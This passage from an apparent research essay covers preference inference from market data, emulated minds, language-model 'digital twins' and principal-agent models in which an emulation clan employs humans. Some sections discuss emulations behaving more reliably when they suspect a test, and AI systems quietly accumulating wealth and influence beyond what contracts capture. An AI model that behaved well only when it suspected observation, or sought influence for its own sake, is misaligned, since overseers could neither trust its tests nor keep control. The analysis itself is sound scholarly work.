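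Payson, Dwyer and Payson argue that basic assumptions behind these models have gone unexamined because the people who produce, apply, defend and criticise the estimates rarely talk to each other. Governments have relied on such estimates for decades. Lubin, in *Trump team accused of lowering the dollar value of human life*, reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency valued a life at about $11.7 million. In January 2026, according to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency stopped assigning a dollar value to the health benefits of its air pollution rules because, it said, the figures had implied unwarranted certainty.

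### What disappears when purchases are added up

Wage studies at least record what each worker earns. Often an observer sees only prices and totals, such as how many apples a whole country bought. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that these totals need show almost none of the structure of individual choices. Their theorem is about excess demand, the amount people want at given prices minus the amount they already own:

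$$Z(p) = \sum_n \left[x_n(p,\; p\cdot\omega_n) - \omega_n\right]$$

Here $p$ is the list of prices, $\omega_n$ is what person $n$ owns at the start, and $x_n$ is what she would choose to have if she sold it all and spent the proceeds. Excess demand must depend only on relative prices, and its total value must be zero, because each person spends exactly her proceeds. The theorem is that any continuous function with these two properties could be the excess demand of a population of perfectly consistent people, if there are at least as many people as goods and no price is close to zero.

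This happens because prices also change incomes. When pears become more expensive, pear growers get richer and may eat more pears, while everyone else eats fewer. Total demand for pears could rise, fall, or rise and then fall, depending on who owns what and who likes what. The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that "in the aggregate, the hypothesis of rational behavior has in general no implications".

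An observer who also knows each person's income can recover much of the structure. Suppose a nurse with $18 a week and a porter with $4 a week are the only shoppers in a village, and nobody records who buys what. In the first week, apples cost $2 and pears $1, and the two of them buy all 10 apples and both pears on sale. Since there are only two pears, the nurse must buy at least eight apples. In the second week, the prices are swapped and they buy the two apples and 10 pears on sale, so she must buy at least eight pears.

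Whatever she bought, each week's basket would have cost at most $12 in the other week, when she had $18 to spend. So each week she turned down the other week's basket although it was cheaper, and no fixed ranking of baskets fits both choices. The observer can conclude this without seeing any of her purchases.

He couldn't have done this without knowing the incomes. Perhaps the nurse eats only apples and the porter only pears, and the nurse had $20 in the first week and $2 in the second, while the porter had $2 and then $20. That would explain the same prices and totals perfectly.

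Brown and Matzkin (1996), in *Testable Restrictions on the Equilibrium Manifold*, proved that such tests exist in general for economies in which people trade what they own. They required every person's purchases to satisfy Afriat's inequalities, the test for a single consistent shopper, and added two conditions. In every observation $i$, each person $n$ spends her whole income, and the purchases add up to the total:

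$$p_i\cdot x^n_i = y^n_i, \qquad \sum_n x^n_i = D_i$$

The observer knows the prices $p$, the incomes $y$ and the totals $D$, but not the purchases $x$, which are known in Afriat's test. The data pass if some values of the unknowns satisfy all the conditions.

In principle, he can turn these conditions into a test that contains only what he knows. *Three Lectures on The Walrasian Hypotheses for Exchange Economies* (Brown, 1997) compares this to finding out whether $ax^2 + bx + c = 0$ has a real solution, which only takes checking that $b^2 - 4ac$ isn't negative. But for a large economy, the calculation can take impossibly long.

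### Getting individual preferences back

Passing a test shows only that some set of preferences fits. Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002), in *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, later published in 2004, go further and show when only one set fits. Their observer sees how prices respond to small changes in what each person owns. If person $n$ receives a little more of good $j$, excess demand for good $k$ changes at the rate

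$$\frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial \omega_n^j} = p_j\,\frac{\partial x_n^k}{\partial y_n} - \delta_{jk}$$

where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j$ and $k$ are the same good and 0 otherwise. The first term is what she does with the money, since an extra pear makes her richer by the price of a pear. The second is the pear itself, which somebody now has to eat.

Suppose the observer gives a pear to the nurse and notes the new prices, then gives the pear to the porter instead. The supply of pears is the same both times, so any change in prices must come from differences in how they spend an extra dollar. If tea is more expensive when the nurse gets the pear than when the porter does, she probably spends more of that dollar on tea than he does. Chiappori et al. prove that by tracking such differences across many prices and incomes, the observer can recover each person's whole pattern of demand, and from that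 their preferences.

The proof works only if there are at least three goods and people divide an extra dollar differently as they get richer, so it fails for anyone who splits her spending in the same proportions however rich she is. It also fails if the observer sees only the total supply of each good and there are at least as many people as goods, because almost any smooth pattern of prices then fits.

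Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2021), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, prove that if someone prefers one basket to another, a finite number of observations of prices, incomes and total demand will reveal it. But after any given number of observations, there are still pairs of baskets for which the data don't show which one is preferred, and the proof assumes a kind of smoothness in people's preferences that no finite amount of data can test.

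One nurse's pear has no visible effect on prices in a country of millions, so Chiappori and his co-authors suggest using the method in villages and households, or in large economies made up of a few classes of similar people. All these results assume that people choose what they want, so anyone relying on them would mistake temptations like Alice's doughnut for preferences.

### Whose wants count

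A market gives more weight to people with more money. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, work this out exactly for people who always split their spending in the same way at given prices, whatever their income. If incomes are fixed, such a population buys exactly what one imaginary consumer with all its money would buy. Let $E_k(p)$ be the cost to person $k$ of reaching a fixed level of satisfaction at prices $p$. The imaginary consumer's cost is

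$$\ln E(p) = \sum_k \beta_k \ln E_k(p)$$

where $\beta_k$ is person $k$'s share of total income. Someone with 1,000 times the income therefore counts 1,000 times as much.

The imaginary consumer can give a misleading picture of how people are doing. In one of Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's examples, put here in terms of tea and medicine, a population spends $1 on tea and $2 on medicine whatever the prices. A new policy raises the price of tea from $1 to $32 and cuts the price of medicine from $64 to $32. If everyone splits their money between the goods in this proportion, the change hurts them as much as losing half their income, or $1.50 in total. But the market data would be the same if one person had $1 and bought only tea, while another had $2 and bought only medicine. The tea drinker's loss would then be worth about $0.97 and the medicine buyer's gain $2, a net gain of $1.03. (The paper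 prints a larger gain, apparently because of an arithmetic error.)

### Beliefs hidden in prices

Prices also depend on what people expect. Suppose a logger wants $1,000 a year to accept a risk of death that she believes is 1 in 20,000, so she values a statistical life at $20 million. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, a researcher using the official accident records will calculate $10 million, underestimating the value she places on her life because she underestimates the risk. Similarly, truck drivers' wages might rise because young people expect automation to end the job, even if nobody has come to dislike driving.

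Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if some event happens, seem to measure beliefs alone. But a dollar can be worth more to the buyer in some circumstances than in others. If $\pi$ is the probability she gives the event, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the values to her of an extra dollar if it happens and if it doesn't, the most she will pay for a small contract is

$$q = \frac{\pi m_1}{\pi m_1 + (1-\pi)m_0}$$

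Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 10% chance that her hospital will close, and a dollar would be worth 2.25 times as much to her if it did, because she would need money badly. She will pay up to 20 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the hospital closes. Someone who thinks the chance is 20%, but wouldn't need money any more than usual if it closed, would pay the same. Share prices also reflect both beliefs and needs, since a share that does well in a recession is worth more to people who might lose their jobs in one.

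Wealth also affects prices. Suppose each trader spreads her money over "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to the probabilities she gives them. The price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by money. If one trader has $900 and thinks "yes" is 80% likely, and nine others have $100 between them and think it is 20% likely, a "yes" contract that pays $1 will trade at 74 cents. To separate beliefs from values, an observer needs other evidence, such as what each trader forecasts when she has nothing to gain either way, or which risks she already carries.

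### A market full of copies

Hanson thinks emulations could displace humans in most jobs. Wage data would then be mainly about emulations, and a clan of a million copies of one person would appear in the data a million times. A researcher who treated the copies as separate people would get a very precise estimate of that one person's trade-offs. Counting each clan once would partly correct for this, but if nearly all workers were copies of a thousand people, the data would provide evidence about a thousand people at most.

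Copying also changes who the marginal worker is. Copies of one contract lawyer could push down the wage for contract law, and copies of a nurse who would work New Year's Eve for an extra $10 could bring the bonus for that shift down from $80 to $10. Extra pay for dangerous work would fall in the same way. Wages would then reveal almost nothing about the preferences of anyone except the competent person in the world most willing to do the job.

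In consumer markets, people's preferences count in proportion to the money they spend. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev point out that two people with identical preferences create the same total demand as one person with those preferences and their combined income. A million copies with $1 each therefore have the same weight as one human with $1 million and the same tastes. If the copies are poor, the preferences of a large part of the population could have almost no effect on any price except that of computing time.

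Prediction markets would have both problems, since a million traders who are recent copies of one person may all be repeating one mistake.

Copying could also make preferences easier to recover. Clans are close to the classes of similar people that Chiappori and his co-authors had in mind, and a change in a whole clan's wealth might move prices visibly. If all the copies had the same income, an observer could divide the clan's purchases by the number of copies. This doesn't work if their incomes differ. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed, in a theorem Brown describes, that excess demand can take almost any form even if everyone has identical preferences and a fixed share of total income, as long as the shares differ. The observer would therefore have to know how much money each copy had, and check that their preferences were still the same.

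### Danger pay with a saved copy

Suppose an emulated nurse takes a job with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance that an accident destroys the computer she runs on. The hospital saves a copy of her every midnight and will restart her from the latest copy, so on average an accident costs her half a day of memories. If losing a day's memories is as bad for her as losing a day of life, and a year of life is worth $700,000, half a day is worth about $960. She should accept the risk for about 10 cents a year. A researcher who didn't know about the copies would conclude from her pay that she valued her life at about $960.

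The premium would also depend on how reliable the file was. If one restoration in 1,000 fails for good, and she values her life at $10 million, that adds $10,000 to the average cost of an accident and raises her premium to about $1.10 a year. Most of that would be for the small chance of permanent death, although in nearly every accident she would lose only an afternoon.

If some emulations were saved daily and others yearly, and their jobs were otherwise alike, the difference in danger pay would show how much they would give up to keep their memories. A researcher would have to allow for income, because an emulation on very low wages would accept less for any risk, and check who received the money. If an owner kept the emulation's wages, the premium would reflect the owner's cost of replacing it.

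The calculation also assumes that she expects to survive as the restored copy. An emulation who thinks she would die, and somebody else would wake up with her memories, might want the full $1,000 for the same job. Employers would hire the one who asked for $1.10, so nobody could tell from the wage that the other had objected.

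## Predicting an emulated mind's preferences from human data and test copies

Everyone in existing economic data had one body, thought at one speed and expected to die once. An emulated nurse will have to decide whether to make a copy of herself, whether her employer may delete that copy after its shift, and whether to accept an edit that lets her work without rest. No wage study covers these decisions, but her employer can try to predict them by extrapolating from human behaviour or, once she exists as a file, by experimenting on copies of her.

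### What should carry over

If the scan is faithful, an emulated nurse starts out wanting what she wanted before. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson told Horgan that emulations would mostly keep the human range of desires, even ones that no longer serve a purpose. The nurse may still look forward to lunch, although skipping it would do her no harm.

Her preferences are harder to predict than her values, because they also depend on facts that emulation changes. Human data help much more with some decisions than with others:

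| Kind of decision | Example | How much human data help |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar options | Sitting with a patient or finishing the charts | A good guide at first |
| Familiar values, new facts | Danger pay for someone with a saved copy | The value carries over, but the price doesn't |
| A new option that resembles several old ones | Letting the hospital delete a copy after an hour | Depends on which comparison she accepts |
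| No close human parallel | Removing her own capacity for boredom | Very little |

Danger pay is easy to predict from human data. An economist who knew that a copy of the nurse was saved every night could have worked out that the extra pay she would want for a risky job would fall from $1,000 a year to about 10 cents.

The nurse's price for letting an hour-old copy be deleted is harder to predict. If she thinks of the deletion as a death, wage data suggest a price of at least $10 million. If she thinks of it as losing one hour, and a year of life is worth $700,000, the price is about $80. The first figure is 125,000 times the second, and the wage data don't show which way she will think of it.

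People change themselves with drugs, therapy and religion. But nobody has been able to try a new personality for a week and then restore the old one, so we know little about who would want such an edit.

Hanson expects the most entrenched features of the human mind to last longest, especially those that support social life or that we share with most mammals. He thinks emulations are more likely to lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting than to lose any large ability. If so, records of how the nurse treated her colleagues will stay useful for longer than records of her hobbies.

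### Hanson's two comparison groups

Hanson's *The Age of Em* is the most ambitious attempt to predict emulations from human data. It assumes that emulations are cheap, then applies standard results from physics, economics and the social sciences to many details of their lives. In a passage that Caplan quotes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson says he first looks for what is likely to happen if nobody makes a special effort to avoid it. He bases his predictions about values on two groups of humans. He expects emulations to resemble very productive people, because employers would copy those people, and people in poor societies, because emulations would earn low wages.

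The prediction that low wages would bring back farmers' values is a good test of the method because there is independent evidence on how money affects people's values. Caplan objects in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that income and conservatism barely correlate, and that rich people and rich societies are more liberal socially but more conservative economically. Hanson replies that he had cited strong correlations between nations' wealth and culture, and had specified which kind of conservatism he meant.

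Those correlations may well be real, but they don't show whether a person's values would change if their wages fell. Inglehart (2007), in *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values*, argues that people who grow up feeling that survival is precarious tend to put economic and physical security first, while those who can take survival for granted give more weight to autonomy and self-expression. If a nurse in a rich country is scanned at 45, cutting her wage to the cost of her hardware doesn't change her childhood. And if emulated children are rare, as Hanson himself expects, few emulations would grow up on such wages.

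Lottery wins come closer to an experiment on adults. In *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, Powdthavee and Oswald compared the same people before and after a win. Winners tended to switch towards right-wing parties and become less egalitarian, and larger wins had larger effects. If losing money has the opposite effect, emulations who used to be comfortable should want more redistribution. In the passages that Oesterheld quotes, Hanson's farmer-like emulations want less. The lottery study doesn't test Hanson's claims about honour, religion or self-control, and a windfall is very different from permanent poverty. But the study is evidence against using comparisons between countries to predict how an adult would react to low wages.

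The two comparison groups also lead to different predictions. Hanson says that emulations would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. But nobody has observed such people living near subsistence among copies of themselves, and the method has no rule for deciding which resemblance matters more. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan shows how sensitive the results are by reassessing the book's forecasts on the assumption that emulations are docile and "robot-like". Some hold up even better, while others reverse, such as the forecast that products will become less varied.

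Hanson's second argument, in *How Culturally Plastic?*, doesn't depend on how poverty affects individuals. He points out that when an older era's values conflicted with a new era's main activities, the old values always gave way, and that emulations would have thousands of subjective years to adapt. This is a better argument, but it makes data from today's poor countries less relevant, because emulations would be adapting to an economy unlike any of theirs. The prediction that emulations will work hard is fairly safe, since selection alone could produce hard workers, but the prediction that they will care more about honour is much weaker.

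### Programs that imitate individuals

Hanson extrapolates from groups, but since 2024 researchers have used language models to predict how particular people would answer questions or behave in experiments. These models imitate recorded behaviour and contain nothing copied from anyone's brain, so they are not brain emulations. They can still be used to test how well a record of someone's past predicts what she will do next.

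Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. A language model then received each person's transcript or survey answers, without the answers it had to predict, and tried to respond as that person would. Two weeks later the participants answered the same questions again. A revised version of the study, which uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, gives these results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances:

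| Method | Share of answers it got right |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model told only the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given the interview and surveys | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person herself, two weeks later | 79.5% |

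Researchers often divide a program's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the original study's well-known figure of 85% is a ratio of this kind. On the newer figures the ratio is 72.8/79.5, or 92%, but giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the same measure without using any information about the individual. A better measure is how much a model improves on that baseline. The best prompted model gained 13.5 of the 20.2 points between the most common answer and the person's own consistency, or about two thirds.

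The model was much less accurate at predicting choices with money at stake. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions in the economic games were off by an average of 0.29 when it had the interview and surveys, and 0.27 when it had only demographics. Predicting the average choice for everybody gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Park and colleagues found that the model played too rationally, and suggest that people may express their values in interviews without showing how they act on them when incentives change. A hospital faces the same problem when it tries to predict what its nurse will accept for an hour-long copy.

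### New questions

Other researchers have built "digital twins" from questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes the main public dataset, Twin-2K-500, which covers 2,058 Americans and includes personality tests, economic preferences and experiments on common biases. Twins built from it were about 72% accurate, which is 88% of people's consistency with their own answers.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on topics from luxury goods to hiring algorithms. Each twin had its human's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average accuracy was 74.8%. A model given only demographics scored 74.6%, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

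Accuracy here means how close a twin's answer is to the person's, which can be high even if the twins' answers don't distinguish one person from another. If three people answer 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale and all three twins answer 4, accuracy is 89%. So Peng and colleagues also checked whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same. The correlation averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

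The twins were also too alike, relied on stereotypes and behaved more rationally than the humans. They represented some groups better than others and had ideological biases. They estimated the average answer to a question roughly as well as asking ten people would.

These results conflict with Park's less than they seem to. Park and colleagues mostly report how many of a person's answers the model got right, which gives the model credit for answers that nearly everyone gives. They also removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the remaining questions were about work, religion, family and politics, which the interview covered. The interview contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about things that nobody had mentioned before. This difference matters for emulations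 because almost everything about copying and deletion is new.

Another approach is to model people in general. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained a language model on 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people it hadn't seen, it predicted choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one experiment. Its average score corresponds to giving a probability of about 64% to the choice each person made, against 57% for the specialised models. It also did better than they did when a familiar task had a new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) and when a task had three options instead of the two in similar training tasks.

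Centaur may need less understanding of a task than these results suggest. It sees a participant's earlier choices before predicting the next one, and people's choices have patterns, such as a habit of repeating the last answer. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for the four tasks on which it did best with an order always to answer J. A program that followed instructions would have answered J every time, but Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did, though less well than before. When everything was removed except the sequence of choices, it still predicted better than those models on two of the four tasks. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction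 times differed considerably from a human's.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. Training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant made it worse at predicting people, and the gap was wider in newer models, perhaps because this training replaces human errors with correct answers. Telling a model about a participant's age, education, diagnosis or questionnaire results made practically no difference to its predictions of that person's choices. These details contain far less information than a two-hour interview, so the result doesn't contradict Park and colleagues. Centaur improved predictions on tasks outside its training, which suggests that better methods could help.

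Whole populations are easier to predict than individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that uses no interviews or individual records. On new questions, about 4.7% of respondents would have had to change their answers to make its forecast exactly right. Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, reduced this to 3.3%. A hospital could use such a forecast to guess what share of nurses would agree to be copied, assuming that they answered honestly and knew what being copied would be like. It could not use the forecast to predict whether its own nurse would agree.

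A real emulation would not necessarily fail in the same way. Linssen and Koene compare weather forecasts based on statistics from previous days with forecasts based on a detailed simulation of the atmosphere. Both may be accurate in ordinary weather, but the simulation should be more accurate in conditions that nobody has recorded. An emulation is like the simulation, so a hospital that wants to know how the nurse would react to an offer of deletion would do much better to ask her emulation than a language model trained on her diary.

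### Asking the same nurse a thousand times

The hospital could also ask her repeatedly without her knowing. A human who hears the same question twice remembers her first answer, and her answer to one question affects her answer to the next. The hospital could avoid both problems by saving the emulated nurse at nine in the evening, starting 1,000 copies from that file and giving each copy one offer. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so the hospital would have many files to choose from.

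The offer might be to let the hospital make a copy that works for a while and is then deleted, with payment to the nurse's clan. The hospital changes one feature at a time:

| Payment | Copy's life before deletion | Share of test copies that accept |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 hour | 50% |
| $200 | 1 hour | 73% |
| $200 | 1 day | 50% |

With 1,000 copies for each row, these shares would be accurate to within about three points. The first and last rows show that, for this nurse on this evening, another 23 hours of life for the doomed copy has to come with about another $100. An experimenter with human subjects can only compare groups of different people, or ask one person several questions and hope that the order doesn't affect the answers. The hospital can measure how order affects this nurse's answers by making both offers to some copies in one order and to others in reverse.

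If the software were deterministic and every copy received exactly the same input, all 1,000 would give the same answer. Any variation must come from sources such as random noise in the simulated neurons or small differences in when the offer arrives. If the modellers set the noise too high, a nurse who would nearly always refuse could seem undecided. The percentages are therefore only as accurate as the emulation's model of noise, though such an error might distort a 50% point like those in the table less than it would the other figures.

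Repeating the test from many files would separate noise from changes of mood or opinion, which human data mix together. Say the hospital saves the nurse on 100 evenings, runs 100 copies from each file, and finds that 60% of all copies accept an offer. It could be that about 60 copies from each file accept, because she is always torn, or that every copy accepts on 60 evenings and none accepts on the other 40, because her choice depends entirely on what sort of day she has had. Park's participants changed about a fifth of their answers in two weeks, and nobody can tell how much of that was noise and how much was a change of mood or opinion. If two copies run from the same file of an emulation disagreed just as often, the participants' changes would be mostly noise.

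Some questions that are only thought experiments for humans could also be tested on emulations. Oesterheld mentions making 19 copies of an emulation and having them play a game in which each decides whether to give to the others. The results would show whether the emulation treats her copies' decisions as linked to her own, which might strongly affect how a clan behaves.

### What the copies can't settle

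The hospital might describe the same offer to some copies as "forgetting an afternoon" and to others as "dying at five o'clock". If 80% accept the first version and 30% the second, the hospital has measured the effect of the wording precisely, but it still doesn't know which answer reflects what she wants. Testing more copies can't settle this, for the same reason that better data on Alice's walk couldn't show whether she really wanted the doughnut.

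The copies may also guess that they are in a test. Hanson expects emulations to agree to spend time in simulations that they can't tell from reality, and to suspect one whenever something unusual happens, which would make them especially loyal and reliable at those moments. Suppose the nurse always reports a mistake when she suspects a test, and does so 60% of the time otherwise. If she is suspicious in 90% of tests but only 10% of real cases, she will report 96% of mistakes in tests and 64% in real life. The hospital could make its tests more realistic, but the choices that matter most, such as whether to help overthrow the management, are unusual enough to look suspicious however well it stages them. (Such tests also involve deceiving and deleting copies, with the ethical costs already described.)

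Starting every copy from the same file also has a drawback: each copy meets the offer for the first time, so the hospital learns only about first reactions. Someone who is horrified by deletion on her first evening as an emulation may feel differently after a month among colleagues who go through it daily. To find out, the hospital has to let some copies live through that month before asking them, and by then they will no longer be in the same state as the nurse it saved.

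### How long the answers last

The results still describe the nine o'clock file, but the working nurse keeps changing. Assuming a yearly correlation of 0.98, as earlier, and no permanent part to the attitude being measured, her scores would correlate at only 0.82 with the original results after ten subjective years, which take less than four days at a thousand times human speed. She could change much faster in her first weeks as an emulation, when nearly everything is new.

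The hospital can repeat the tests regularly or try to predict how the nurse's preferences will change. Hanson notes that emulations could learn a good deal about their own futures by watching older copies in the same jobs. If the working nurse runs at human speed, a faster copy could live through the next ten years in a few days and then report how she feels about deletion.

One such copy may be a poor guide. If the copy and the nurse change independently, the correlation between their scores after ten years is $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, lower than the 0.82 from assuming that the nurse's present scores won't change. A hundred fast copies would be more useful, because averaging their answers would cancel out most of the effects of chance events and leave the changes that the job tends to cause. The forecast would fail if something happened on the real ward that none of the copies had lived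 through.

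## How a stronger party can get weaker human agents to do its work

A hospital that owns an emulated nurse's file has great power over her. A clan of emulations that owned its own computers could have similar power over biological humans. But until it had good enough robots and full legal rights, the clan would still need people to replace a broken cooling pump, sign the lease on the building and calm the neighbours when they complained about the noise.

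Here the clan is the principal and the human is its agent. Most people who worry about powerful AI worry about the reverse case, in which humans give work to an AI that understands more than they do, and they can't tell whether it is doing what they want. The human agent is weaker than the clan, but he still knows things that it may not, such as whether he tightened the bolts. We assume for now that the clan has to win his cooperation and can't just take what it wants.

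### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Say the clan hires a technician to service its pumps every night. Working carefully costs him $10 in effort, meaning that he would do it for $10 but no less. It raises the chance that the computers run until morning from 40% to 80%. The clan sees only whether they ran. It pays him a bonus $b$ if they did and nothing if they didn't, and it can't take money from him. He will be careful if

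$$0.8b - 10 \ge 0.4b$$

so the bonus has to be at least $25. His expected pay is then 0.8 × 25 = $20, which is $10 more than the least he would accept. That $10 is his agency rent. It is also exactly what he could expect to earn by being careless, since the computers would still run on 40% of nights.

Competition for the job doesn't remove the rent. If another technician offers to do it for a bonus of $20, the clan should refuse, because careful work would cost him $10 and add only $8 to his expected pay. He could instead offer to pay $10 a night in advance for the job, but people who need the work badly may not have the money.

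The rent also prevents some useful work. Careful work adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a good night, so it is worth its $10 cost whenever a night of computing is worth more than $25. But the clan has to pay $20 for it, so it will pay only if the night is worth more than $50.

The clan can reduce the rent by watching him. If a camera catches careless work half the time, and he then loses his bonus, the condition becomes

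$$0.8b - 10 \ge 0.5 \times 0.4b$$

The bonus falls to about $16.70, his expected pay to $13.30 and his rent to $3.30. If the camera always catches careless work, a bonus of $12.50 is enough and the rent is zero. Better monitoring therefore lowers the technician's pay even if he never shirks. The monitor's mistakes raise the clan's costs, though. If the first camera also wrongly accused him on one careful night in ten, the clan would have to raise the bonus, and his rent would rise from $3.30 to about $3.85.

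### Fines and force

The clan could also fine him. If it pays him $15 when the computers run and takes $10 when they fail, he is still $25 better off on a good night than a bad one, so he still works carefully. But he now expects to earn 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 10 = $10, which just covers his effort, so he would leave if the clan raised the fine without raising the bonus.

If he can't leave, the clan can pay him nothing and fine him $25 for every failure. Careful work then costs him $10 in effort and an average of $5 in fines, while careless work costs him an average of $15 in fines. Because the totals are equal, he is just willing to be careful, but he is on average $15 a night worse off than if he had never met the clan.

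| What the clan can do | Bonus | Fine | His expected pay, after fines | His gain or loss after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See only the result | $25 | None | $20 | +$10 |
| Catch half of careless work | $16.70 | None | $13.30 | +$3.30 |
| Catch all careless work | $12.50 | None | $10 | $0 |
| Fine him, if he can leave | $15 | $10 | $10 | $0 |
| Fine him, if he can't leave | None | $25 | −$5 | −$15 |

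So his freedom to leave matters more to him than anything about the job itself. In Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky's model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), an employer can spend money on "guns", which make refusing the job worse for the worker. Every dollar by which the clan worsens the technician's life outside the job lets it cut his expected pay by a dollar. In the model, coercion makes workers work harder but always reduces the combined welfare of worker and employer. Employers coerce most when workers have poor alternatives.

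Their model also suggests that people wouldn't necessarily be safe just because AI needed them badly. When workers are scarce, each one's output is worth more, which gives employers more reason to use force. But scarcity also improves the offers workers can get elsewhere, which gives employers less reason to use it. Coercion increases if the first effect is larger. A shortage of technicians would probably benefit a technician who had ten rival clans to choose from, but one who could work for only a single clan might be forced to work for it.

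Force works badly for careful tasks, as the economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea explained in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984). Threats get a lot of effort out of people, so they suit heavy, simple work that an overseer can easily check. But frightened people make mistakes, and resentful people can do damage that is hard to trace. This helps explain why, as Hanson described, owners often gave more freedom to slaves who did complex work. If fear made the technician ruin a $500 part one night in twenty, the clan would lose an average of $25 a night, more than the $20 it would have paid him as a free worker.

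This protects people only as long as the clan needs them to be careful. A very capable employer might redesign the work so that it takes little judgement, for example by giving the technician a headset that dictates and checks each turn of the wrench. Threats would then work about as well on him as they did on enslaved workers in sugar fields.

### What economists' models leave out

Economists have studied principals and agents for decades, and Hanson has used their work to question some forecasts about AI. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had described a future in which AI systems pursue poor substitutes for what people want, and some seek influence for its own sake. Hanson took this to imply enormous agency rents, and thought anyone predicting them should explain why AI would be so different from the agents economists already know.

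Christiano doesn't think his scenario needs unusually large rents. If AI systems earned even $10 a night more than they needed and saved it, they could eventually own a great deal without badly cheating any employer. The models don't cover what they would do with that wealth. A bodyguard's rent, for example, is the extra pay he gets because his work is hard to check, and it doesn't include the harm he does if he later joins a coup.

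The models are also of little use for understanding an agent who is much cleverer than the principal. Nearly all assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, whereas people fear that a powerful AI will do something nobody had thought of. An extensive search, with help from several contract theorists, found only two models in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

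The case of a clever principal and a less clever agent is more familiar, because economists have studied how firms write contracts that exploit individuals' mistakes. Suppose the technician wrongly thinks that careful work succeeds 95% of the time. He will accept a bonus of $11 and a fine of $7.50, because he expects to earn just over $10 a night. At the true rate of 80%, he earns $7.30 a night on average for work that costs him $10. He might notice after a few months, but a clan that understood him well could then offer him a new contract that exploits a different mistake.

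Even in this more familiar case, small changes in the assumptions can completely change the best contract, so the technician's numbers illustrate how the incentives work but can't be used to predict actual wages. The models also usually assume that courts enforce contracts. Armstrong objected that human institutions may be too weak to enforce them against advanced AI. One answer is that people would stop using an AI that broke its contracts. This doesn't protect the technician if the clan is the only employer in town, and the courts may not help him if the clan has more influence over the judges than he does.

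### Working for someone a thousand times faster

Speed creates problems for the clan too. If the technician takes 20 minutes to reach a pump, two weeks pass for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed. If he takes 12 hours to answer a question, it waits well over a subjective year. The clan would have to write instructions that covered almost everything that could go wrong, or assign a slower copy to deal with him.

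The slower copy seems the better choice because the clan could afford to have one watch each worker all the time. If the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, a copy at human speed costs about a thousandth as much as her fast colleagues. But for every month she lived through, the rest of the clan would live through 83 subjective years. The clan's values might drift far from hers in that time, and it would then have to worry about whether she was still on its side.

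Greater ability would help the clan most when its human agents have private information, such as the lowest pay they would accept. The 100 nurses who worked on New Year's Eve all got $80, because the hospital couldn't tell who would have come for $10. If their lowest acceptable bonuses were spread evenly between $10 and $80, an employer who could work out each nurse's limit would pay an average of $45, and the total would fall from $8,000 to $4,500. Emulations could try to work out such limits with the same methods used to learn an emulation's preferences. Present methods would do this poorly, since Park and colleagues' model was hardly better than the average at predicting individuals' choices about money.

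The clan would lack some information however clever it was. It couldn't deduce that a pump had a hairline crack if no sensor covered it, and if the technician found one, he could choose whether to mention it. He would be more likely to mention it if he benefited from the pumps lasting, which is a reason for a clever employer to pay him more than the minimum.

### Ants and sabotage

In *We don't trade with ants*, Grace (2023) disputes the argument, sometimes made, that a powerful AI wouldn't bother to deal with humans because humans don't trade with ants. She replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or looking for smoke inside walls. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and might accept $5 worth as payment. Judging by how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, such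 a colony could carry off more than the daily crumbs of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

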